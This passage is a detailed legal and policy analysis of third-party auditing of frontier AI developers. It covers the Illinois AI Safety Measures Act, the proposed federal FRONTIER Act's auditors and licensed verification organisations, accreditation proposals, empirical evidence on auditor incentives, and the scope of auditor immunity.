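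The final wording is stricter than the version Curran criticised, but Didech's later bill was stricter than the enacted law in two respects. It required the experts to work on the audit itself and the auditor to report any promise too unclear to check. Under the enacted law, Auditor A has no express duty to report that Developer D's promise of "industry-leading" security is too vague to audit. A could choose its own interpretation of the promise and report that D had substantially complied.

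### What the clause requires, and who decides

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". That includes "experience employing or contracting with individuals" who are technical experts on frontier model safety. The Act does not specify how an auditor demonstrates competence, or to whom.

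In practice D is the first to decide whether A is competent, because D hires the auditor. D needs nobody's approval and does not have to justify its choice to the state, whereas a developer that signs the EU code must explain its choice of model evaluators to the AI Office. The Attorney General could later sue D for failing to have the required audit performed, and a court would then decide whether A was competent. D would risk a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. But the Attorney General might not notice that A lacked competence, because the audit report must list the people involved but need not give their qualifications.

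The Act requires an auditor to have experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise. It does not require the auditor itself to have that expertise, although Levi and colleagues summarise the clause as if it did. Read literally, the clause allows the experience to be entirely in the past. If A had hired a former METR researcher for three weeks in 2027, it could claim the experience in 2028 even if nobody on D's audit had ever tested a frontier model. A court might well find that insufficient, because such experience is only one part of competence.

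The same wording could exclude an expert who works alone. A researcher who spent ten years on frontier safety before setting up a solo practice might never have employed or contracted with anyone else who had the expertise. Hiring one such colleague would probably solve the problem.

Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Only the two parties are likely to know all their holdings, so the rule depends on their checking honestly. The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares surely count, and the audit fee does not, because the Act expressly allows the developer to pay for the work. Consulting is harder to classify. An auditor that earned $20 million a year from advising the developer would have more to lose than many shareholders, but a contract for services is not obviously a financial interest in the client.

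The ban applies to the audit firm and does not mention its staff. If one of A's auditors held $3 million of D's shares, A would have to disclose the conflict in its report, but the Act would not clearly stop that person from taking part in the audit. A research relationship need not involve a financial interest, so Malackowski and Malackowski go too far when they suggest that the law forbids the research relationships many evaluation labs have with developers. However, a lab that received valuable free access to D's models might have to argue that this access is not a financial interest.

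The Act also does not limit what share of A's income can come from D, or require D to change auditors after a set number of years. It does not expressly stop A from auditing a framework that A helped to write, though a court could find that such an audit was not "independent".

D may not make any part of the auditor's fee depend on the audit's results. A $500,000 bonus for a clean report would be illegal, but a flat fee of $2 million is allowed, even if both sides expect D to look for another auditor after a harsh report. The Attorney General would probably need to see the contract to check this, since the report does not have to include the fee.

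**The signature** is the easiest requirement to check. The lead auditor must sign the report, "certifying the results of the audit", but does not need a particular licence or previous experience leading an audit. As with SB 1047, the word "certifying" could expose the signer to a fraud claim.

The competence an auditor needs depends on the scope of the audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a relatively modest check of whether a developer followed its own framework. That is mostly right, but the auditor must report on compliance with the whole of section 10 of the Act, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If D had published a claim that its new model gives attackers no meaningful help with biological weapons, A would have to judge whether the claim was misleading. The Act excuses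 statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but A would also need expert help to judge whether the claim met that standard.

### Do the accountants' standards apply?

Among American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a particular rulebook for audits of financial statements. Their separate attestation standards would be more suitable for an audit of D, but under a strict reading of the Act, an accountant who used them would not be following the standards it requires.

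Courts often give technical terms their technical meaning, and the legislature added this one to a draft that already required "best practices". However, the Act does not define the term or concern financial statements, and its competence clause mentions AI safety but not accounting. The federal government's standards for auditing public programmes also have almost the same name, "generally accepted government auditing standards", and cover much more than accounts.

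The public debate is also evidence against the strict reading. Opponents complained that no generally accepted standards existed for frontier AI, so they presumably did not think the phrase meant the accountants' existing rules. A court would probably read the phrase more loosely, as requiring what auditors generally accept, such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence and staying independent. A would then largely choose its own method, but the report must describe that method, so readers could at least see what A had done.

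The strict reading would have the advantage of bringing in the accountants' detailed independence rules, which could cover the staff shareholdings and consulting work that the Act leaves unclear.

On either reading, A may have trouble keeping proper records. Auditors normally keep enough evidence on file for another auditor to follow their reasoning. The Act gives A access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but D may restrict note-taking and copying and may require A to read documents on D's premises. If A could read D's release approvals but not take notes, it would struggle to document which approval lacked a test report, or to defend its work in court years later. A would do well to settle these terms with D before accepting the job.

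### Does the auditor need an accounting licence?

Illinois, like other states, reserves some work for licensed public accountants, most clearly opinions on financial statements. Many states also reserve reports issued under the accountants' own auditing or attestation standards, following a model law that the profession helped write.

To show that it had followed the Act, an evaluator such as METR might write in its report that it had worked under "generally accepted auditing standards". A licensing authority could read that as a claim to have done an accountant's work. The Act would not protect METR, because section 30 leaves everyone's duties under other laws in place.

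Still, the legislature probably did not mean to limit these audits to accountants. The Act refers only to "a third party", and the legislature could easily have required a licence. Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, also said that he expected small specialist firms to be able to do the work. The safest course for an unlicensed auditor is to describe its methods in its own words or to have a licensed firm sign the report. The second option also has a financial advantage, because Illinois gives licensed accountants some protection against negligence claims by outsiders. The department that licenses accountants could resolve much of the doubt by publishing its view.

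### No accreditor, and no penalty for the auditor

The Act does not create a body to accredit, license or register auditors. The state's emergency management agency, which administers the law, will publish a list of large frontier developers but not of auditors. The agency can set the form of developers' disclosure statements, charge them fees and recognise equivalent federal rules, but the Act gives it no power to make rules on auditors' qualifications or methods. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required binding state rules on audits.

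If the agency recognised a federal law with audit requirements at least as strict as those of Illinois, developers could choose to follow the federal law instead. Its rules on auditors would then apply to them in place of the Illinois rules.

Only developers face civil penalties for breaking the audit rules. The Act also has no specific ban on auditors knowingly misstating their findings, although SB 1047 and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 both did. If A carelessly failed to notice that D had released the model without a biological-weapons test, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from D for breaking its own framework, but nothing from A under the Act. The Act preserves injured people's existing remedies but gives them no new right to sue, so any claim against A would depend on ordinary law.

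State officials may not notice a poor audit. The developer must send them the audit report but may redact trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety. The 11 May version of the bill would have let officials ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The enacted version lets the developer keep its own redactions even when officials ask for the report.

### Objections and replies

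The new wording did not satisfy TechNet, a coalition of technology executives. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the committee on 20 May that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails".

The trade association NetChoice went further in its testimony to a House committee, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Bos (2026) argued there that developers would face an impossible choice between hiring "non-existent auditors" and risking a $3 million penalty. She added that no auditor could assess compliance with undefined terms such as "unreasonable" risk or "severe emotional distress" in children. Those two phrases come from Didech's earlier bill and do not appear in SB 315. Her complaint about "meaningful" human oversight did apply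 to SB 315, which uses that word in its definition of catastrophic risk. The committee approved the bill the same day by 12 votes to 0.

After the House vote, technology trade associations asked the governor to veto the bill. NetChoice's *VETO Letter SB 315* (2026) repeated that companies could not comply with standards that did not exist. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked Illinois to first find out whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply and whether the state should license them. It cited Virginia, which had ordered a study of similar questions.

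The Act does not require a certified auditor or a recognised method for auditing AI. A team of accountants and evaluators could probably meet its wording today, so calling compliance impossible is an exaggeration. A vague rule is more likely to produce weak audits than no audits at all. But developers can fairly complain about uncertainty, because they cannot find out in advance whether the Attorney General will accept their auditor.

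The charge of subjectivity is fair for some of the work. Two competent auditors should agree on whether D ran a promised test. But the auditor must also assess whether D's public statements on risk were misleading and whether its senior staff had enough authority to enforce the framework, and competent auditors could easily disagree about either.

Didech replied that enough auditors would be available. He said that he had consulted House legal staff and that a working group of lawmakers had researched whether companies could do these audits effectively (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). He pointed to "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms. But the accounting firms may not accept the work, because developers' frameworks rarely give them suitable criteria.

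The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare, and that the law will encourage them to develop standards and expertise. This is plausible, since few firms will invest in a service that nobody has to buy. But there will be few customers, so demand from Illinois alone may not support many specialist firms.

Malackowski and Malackowski argue from history that someone first finds a way to measure a thing, and a profession then forms around the measurement. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in Chicago in 1894, when faulty wiring was burning down buildings, and the Chicago Board of Trade, which had earlier introduced standard grades for grain. By that account, Illinois has acted out of order, because it has required the audits before anyone has agreed how to do them. Their third example,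 the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, also fits imperfectly, because accountants were already certifying company accounts by then, as the *Ultramares* case shows.

### Preparing for the first audits

Ten days after the signing, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposed that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Courts would not have to follow it, but it would give D some idea of what officials expected. The guidance would be most useful if it explained what evidence shows competence and whether the technical experts must work on the audit itself. The Center also wants developers to replace vague commitments with ones an auditor can check.

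The agency's first annual report, which may recommend changes to the Act, is due by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit duty begins. Improvements that depend on the report will therefore come too late for the first audits.

The timetable is also awkward because the duties to follow a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. If A finished its work in February 2028, it would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. The Act sets no deadline for the first audit report, so D could hire A early in the year and ask for a report at the end of it, which would give A several releases to check.

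Developers can also practise before then. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, so A could carry out a trial audit of D's conduct in 2027. If D's staff could not find the test report for a release during the trial, D would have time to fix its records, and perhaps run the missing test, before the Illinois duty began.

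## Proposals to license, register or accredit AI auditors

In Illinois, a developer will choose its own auditor, and nobody else will have to approve the choice. Other proposals would give an outsider some control over who may audit. Some would create a board to inspect auditors, others would require auditors to get a government licence before they start, and the least strict would only put auditors on an official list.

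### A board that inspects auditors

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) made an early case for an audit oversight board in *Outsider Oversight*. They compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make AI developers accountable. They focused mainly on outside auditors who have no contract with the company they examine. These auditors need accreditation mainly so that companies will give them access. An auditor hired by the developer already has access, so a board's main job in that case would be to check the auditor's work.

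The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with it. Its inspectors read a selection of each firm's audit files, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for most others. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints the board's members and approves its rules.

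Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for frontier AI. It would accredit and inspect auditors, and fine them or withdraw their credentials after serious violations. Government would have the final say over its standards. As a private body, it could pay higher salaries than government, which would help it compete for staff who understand the subject.

One inspection method they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. If A had checked three of D's ten releases and missed the one without a biological-weapons test, a second auditor who checked all ten would find it. The board would then have to decide whether A had been careless or unlucky. It could reasonably conclude that three was too few and publish a minimum sample size for all auditors.

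Under the same proposal, credentials would come in tiers. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in subjects such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. Someone with a biosecurity endorsement could judge whether D's weapons test was a serious one, while a colleague with a security endorsement examined how D protects its model weights. Firms would earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality management systems. People without credentials could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, and learn the work that way.

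Separate endorsements for different skills suit AI auditing better than a single qualification would, because few people have all the skills. But an endorsement requires an exam or some other test, and the field has not settled what a competent evaluator of AI alignment needs to know.

Brundage and colleagues accept that such a body may take time to build. In the meantime, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for independent watchdogs, which would report at least quarterly on how many audits the field could handle and on the quality of those being done. One measure of quality would be whether two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

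### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of auditor

The most detailed licensing proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require two kinds of auditor, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

A "large" frontier developer, which has had revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, would hire an auditor each year to check that it followed its own framework. A "very large" developer, which has had revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, would need both this compliance audit and an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body that judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

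| | Compliance auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Does the developer reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Approval needed | None | Licence from the Commerce Department |
| Reports | Every year | At least every six months |
| Fees that depend on the result | Banned by the bill | Left to later rules |
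| Sanction for a bad auditor | None in the bill | Loss of licence |

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as very large. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. With no revenue, it would not count as large either, so it would need neither kind of auditor.

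#### The auditor without a licence

Section 4(c), on the compliance auditor, copies much of the Illinois clause, including its test of competence and its bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result.

The federal bill improves on Illinois's wording in one place. Illinois used the name of the accountants' rulebook, but the federal bill refers to "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods", which an evaluator without an accounting licence could safely claim to have followed.

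The audit under the federal bill would also be narrower than in Illinois. The auditor would only compare the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, a task that suits an auditor with little technical knowledge. In Illinois, the auditor must also report on whether the developer's public statements about risk were misleading.

Under the bill, D would still judge A's competence. A would have no licence that could be revoked, and the penalties in section 4, up to $1 million for each day of a violation, apply to developers. The section also doesn't ban the compliance auditor from lying in its report, although section 5 bans IVOs from doing so. A would face no penalty under the bill for carelessly missing the untested model.

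#### Applying for a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, and would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the rules. Each applicant would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to assess a developer
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carried it out
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change
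- which subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of its own assessors and of any subcontractor

The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of the plan was adequate. Staff qualifications are one of those elements, so the Under Secretary could refuse an applicant whose team knew nothing about biological weapons. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

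The bill sets no minimum degree, exam or years of experience, whereas the international standard for certifiers of AI management systems requires each auditor to have four years of relevant work experience. King writes that the Commerce Department would set minimum technical qualifications, and the bill's wording does imply that its rules will contain some. The bill's flexibility is useful because a researcher who has tested dangerous models for years but never audited a company could qualify, but it would also make the quality of the scheme depend on the officials who read the plans.

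The requirement that an IVO be independent of the AI industry is also puzzling, since AI developers would pay its assessment fees. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much of that income an IVO could accept and whether former employees of developers could work on assessments. Applicants would have to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

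#### What the licensee would have to judge

The IVO must assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Read as plain arithmetic, that standard is weak. Suppose D expects a model to bring society $10 billion in benefits, and the model has a 50% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, a twentieth of the benefits, so the model would pass. Few people would accept a 50% chance of that much damage. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but developers could cite the definition to argue against them.

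The definition also requires skills that no candidate profession offers. An IVO would have to estimate both a model's economic benefits and its usefulness to terrorists. The developer would supply many of the figures on benefits and would have an incentive to inflate them.

#### Doing the work

An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but would remain fully responsible for the result. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality. A large accounting firm could therefore hold the licence and engage METR or SecureBio for the technical work. The international standard for certifiers rules out this arrangement. The bill does not specify how much of the work the licensee must do itself.

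The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment, so D could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The lead partner would sign it and certify that:

- the report was accurate and omitted nothing material
- the IVO was qualified for this assessment
- the IVO had no conflicts of interest
- the work followed the federal rules

The second of these is useful because a licence shows only that an IVO was competent in general when it applied. If the IVO's only biologist had since left, the partner could not honestly certify that it was qualified to assess D's biological-weapons safeguards.

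D would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The IVO comes close to being D's consultant, because it has to recommend corrective action and, six months later, would assess a company that had been following its advice. Certifiers of AI management systems may not recommend specific solutions, because they would later be checking their own advice.

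If the IVO concluded that one of D's models posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Ordinary negligence law leaves unclear whom an inspector must warn about a danger, but this requirement would settle the question for IVOs.

#### Losing the licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that the IVO's plan was materially misleading, that the IVO had departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work, or that the IVO was no longer independent of the industry. Obsolete methods and breaches of the IVO's other duties would also be grounds for revocation.

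The most demanding ground for losing a licence is that models the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary need not show that the IVO was negligent, but the IVO can keep its licence by proving that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to apply it.

Suppose an independent verification organization (IVO) approves a developer's safeguards without noticing that a test is missing. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the IVO loses its licence. If the IVO had reported the omission and told the developer to run the test, and the developer had ignored the instruction, the IVO would keep its licence.

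This gives A a strong reason to look hard, but also to recommend everything it can think of, because a longer list is more likely to include the right remedy. D might then struggle to tell the urgent items from those A included to protect itself.

Losing its licence would be almost the only penalty A could face, because the bill sets no fines for IVOs and makes them immune from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, any barriers to new entrants and the IVOs' independence.

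### What changed between June and July

The bill grew out of a much longer draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The two sponsors published that draft on 4 June to collect comments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under it, any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year would have hired one licensed IVO both to audit compliance and to assess adequacy. The July bill separates the two jobs and reserves the licensed body for the largest companies. That requires fewer scarce experts, but compliance audits no longer need a licensed auditor.

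The June draft would have revoked an IVO's licence when a model it had verified failed, even if the developer had ignored the IVO's advice. The July bill added an exception for ignored advice. It also required an IVO's application plan to cover staff qualifications and subcontractors, whereas the June draft had left qualifications entirely to the licensing body.

That body was to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal centre that already develops tests for advanced models. The draft authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to IVOs and large developers. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal government pay scale allows, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

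The July bill makes the new Under Secretary responsible for licensing but includes neither the money nor the special pay. The omission may be the bill's most serious weakness, because an official who must decide whether "every element" of an IVO's plan is adequate needs staff who know at least as much as the applicant, and such people are scarce and expensive. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply methods to whoever does the licensing.

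The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no step after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September to amend it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

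### Registers, state bills and the UK

California's legislation of September 2026, AB 1405, provides for a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their conduct. The 2025 version of the bill would have required auditors to enrol before carrying out an audit required by state law, and would have let the public report misconduct. A register limited to audits required by state law would not cover Auditor A in California, because the state does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

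A register is cheap and quick to set up, and it gives people a place to send complaints about auditors. If three companies complained that the same auditor had signed reports without opening the files, an official could see the pattern. But registration alone shows only that an auditor has filled in a form.

Two other state bills from 2026 go further. New York's S10373 would provide for third parties to verify compliance, and a California bill would establish a commission on AI standards.

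The FRONTIER Act could block parts of these schemes because it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits of catastrophic risk. A state could not then require developers to use only verifiers on the state's list. It could probably still regulate the verifiers, since the ban protects developers and does not mention auditors.

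It is less clear whether the Illinois audit duty would survive. King reads the ban as covering new state laws, which might spare one already enacted. But "new" could also mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, and the ban applies to enforcing laws as well as adopting them. The sponsors' aim of preventing a "patchwork of state regulations" supports the second reading (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Developers would want Congress to settle this before they paid for two sets of audits.

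The UK government is trying to develop an AI assurance profession before regulating it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills AI assurance requires. Both could later support professional certification. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan covers all AI assurance, so a certificate based on it might be weak evidence that someone can audit frontier models, unless it came with something like Brundage and colleagues' endorsements.

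### Does supervising auditors work?

The best experiment on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the state already controlled who could work as an auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer does.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 factories, divided at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the existing system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

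Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also polluted about a fifth of a standard deviation less.

Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure emissions, so their false readings came from their incentives. State approval had not prevented the false readings. This suggests that licensing AI auditors would do little to prevent false reports while clients still choose and pay them.

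None of the AI proposals includes the whole Gujarat package. The FRONTIER Act comes closest on repeat checks, because the Under Secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, but very large developers would still choose their own IVOs. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly one. With so few developers, assigning auditors by lot would be simple. A licence is meant to address the objection D would raise, that an auditor it didn't choose might be incompetent or careless with its secrets.

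The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also concerned something a second team could measure again. An overseer could repeat A's search for a missing test report in the same way, but could not do so with an adequacy assessment, because that depends more on judgment.

Studies of the PCAOB provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Some countries refused to let its inspectors visit local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared those firms with ones the board could inspect. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differed in other ways that might explain the gap, but the gap did not exist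 before inspections began.

Two decades of inspections have not made bad audits rare. The board's staff reported that about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 had a serious deficiency, meaning the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure is still sobering.

An AI board would also have far fewer audits to learn from. If six developers each had one audit a year and the board repeated one in five, it would repeat about one a year. Over five years, there would be a 67% chance that it repeated at least one of D's audits. That might be enough to worry A, but so few repeats would not produce useful statistics on auditor quality.

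### Capture, a cartel and delay

Critics of licensing worry that the people being supervised will end up controlling the supervisor. In 2019, for example, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because people at the firm had obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect and had altered the files. Some of those involved had moved to KPMG from the PCAOB. Similar moves are likely in AI, where a licensing official who understood frontier models could earn several times as much at a developer.

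Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and audit industries significant representation on the board and fund it from varied sources. They also fear capture by a government, so they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. That would make the board harder for any one government to control, but slower to reach agreement.

The FRONTIER Act is more exposed to political pressure because one appointed official would grant and revoke every licence. An administration that favoured D could threaten an IVO that had criticised D. The bill gives developers a detailed right to a hearing if the government suspends a model, but gives no similar right to an IVO that loses its licence. The IVO would probably have to rely on general administrative law, and might lose its clients during the case.

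A licence can also protect the firms that already have one. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB. They tended to be worse auditors than the firms that stayed, and their former clients seem to have received better audits afterwards. Losing small firms could do more harm in frontier AI, where there are only a handful of auditors and the smallest may be the most competent.

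If only two or three IVOs existed, the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so could leave several developers without an assessor. The threat of revocation would then do little to discipline IVOs. A power to fine an IVO or limit the clients it could take would be a more credible threat. The bill lets the Under Secretary write rules on corrective action for IVOs, which might partly solve this problem.

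King expects competition to prevent a cartel, because developers will avoid an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers would also like an IVO that asks few questions, so King's argument depends on the Commerce Department catching such IVOs. The idea of using competition this way goes back to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which private regulators would compete to meet goals set by government.

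More competition would also make each IVO more dependent on its clients. If one IVO assessed six developers for equal fees, each developer would supply about 17% of its assessment income. If three IVOs assessed two developers each, each developer would supply half of its IVO's assessment income. Assigning IVOs by lot or paying them from a common fund would ease the resulting conflict of interest.

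Licensing would also take time. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by the end of June. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the first licence is granted to one that can take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no IVO qualified. If that first licence came at the end of 2027, the duty would begin at the end of 2028 and the first reports might not arrive until mid-2029.

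The June draft avoided this by setting a fixed deadline of one year after the bill became law. But a fixed deadline can require developers to hire auditors who do not exist, which was NetChoice's complaint about Illinois. The July bill addresses this problem by letting the simpler compliance audits begin a year after it becomes law, with or without licensed IVOs. Its trigger is still crude, because a single IVO with room for one client would start the deadline period for every very large developer.

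## Immunity and safe harbours for AI auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an independent verification organization (IVO) that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence but would rarely have to pay damages. Section 5(q) would replace most of the ordinary negligence law covering an IVO's mistakes with an immunity that has one narrow exception.

Suppose Auditor A holds a federal licence and works as Developer D's IVO. A approves D's safeguards without noticing that one model never had its biological-weapons test, and an attacker later uses that model.

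### What section 5(q) says

The immunity covers all claims under federal and state law for loss "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materialises. A could ask a court to dismiss such a case at the start. The bill requires only that A assessed the model in question and held a licence at the time. A does not have to show that it did the work competently, and it would keep the immunity even if the government later revoked its licence over the same assessment.

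The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. People who lost only property or money could not use this exception. Even if A had taken a bribe to approve D's safeguards, a company whose factory the attack destroyed could recover nothing from A.

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the U.S. Code. A claimant must prove that the defendant acted "intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose", acted "knowingly without legal or factual justification", and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit. Under the Code, this standard is stricter than negligence or recklessness.

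The immunity therefore clearly covers A's careless oversight. It also covers a worse case, in which A sees a release approval with no test report and decides not to ask about it, because that is at most reckless. Even an auditor that lied might be immune. If A knew the test was missing and wrote that D had run it, to keep D's business, A's conduct would probably meet the first two parts of the definition. But A could say that it thought the model was harmless, and a missing test does not by itself make harm very probable.

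The claimant must prove both the misconduct and its link to the injury by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one. Even under the usual standard, a claimant would struggle to show that a correct report would have prevented the attack.

An IVO that followed the bill and all the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations has not committed wilful misconduct "as a matter of law", so a judge could dismiss the case without a jury. An IVO that knowingly lied could not rely on this clause, because the bill separately bans knowing misrepresentation. The clause would mainly help an IVO when the rules were weak. If the rules only required A to check three releases, A could check those three, suspect problems in the others, and still be protected.

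Finally, the claimant gets no court-ordered access to the IVO's files and witnesses (discovery) until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. The best evidence of what A knew would be in those files. A's reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public versions would have redactions. A claimant would probably need an insider or a government investigation to get started.

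### The pandemic law behind it

The definition comes from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), which Congress passed in 2005 to protect those who make and give out vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures in a health emergency. The US health department's *PREP Act Questions and Answers* says the immunity extends from developing and testing a countermeasure to administering it. The health secretary first used the law in 2007 for a bird flu vaccine and used it again for Covid-19.

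The text of the AI bill closely followed its source. The discussion draft that its sponsors published in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 required a claimant to describe the IVO's misconduct in relation to the "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person, although no AI audit involves such a countermeasure. The July bill dropped that pleading rule but kept most of the rest.

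The FRONTIER Act left out the PREP Act's compensation fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation*, the PREP Act restricts victims' ability to recover damages more than most federal laws that limit lawsuits do. In exchange, victims can accept payment from a public fund if Congress puts money in it. The fund has compensated only a small fraction of the people who filed Covid-19 claims.

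The July bill's AI immunity would also have no expiry date and require no emergency. Protection under the PREP Act depends on the health secretary declaring an emergency or a credible risk of one, and the June draft's IVO section would have expired after three years.

The reasons for the PREP Act's liability protections do not transfer easily to independent verification organisations (IVOs) either. A government that needs a vaccine quickly may have to protect the manufacturer, but it can still have a regulator check the vaccine, whereas an IVO's job is to do the checking.

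The FRONTIER Act would be better for claimants than the PREP Act in one respect, because it would allow wilful misconduct cases in any appropriate federal district court. The PREP Act sends them to a single federal trial court, in Washington, D.C. (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2022). A court hearing a case under the FRONTIER Act would mostly apply the law of the state where the misconduct happened, which may be where A wrote its report rather than where the victims live.

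### Where the immunity stops

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The damage in the example is exactly $1 billion. If the attack seriously injured 50 people or fewer, victims could argue that the immunity did not apply and sue A under ordinary law. With one more dollar of damage, A would be immune, so an auditor would face more liability for a medium-sized disaster than for a huge one.

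It is also unclear whether the figures of 50 people and $1 billion refer to the harm that could have happened or the harm that did. Suppose the attack could have killed thousands, but the police stopped it after 30 people were hurt. A would argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised, and the victims would argue that it had not.

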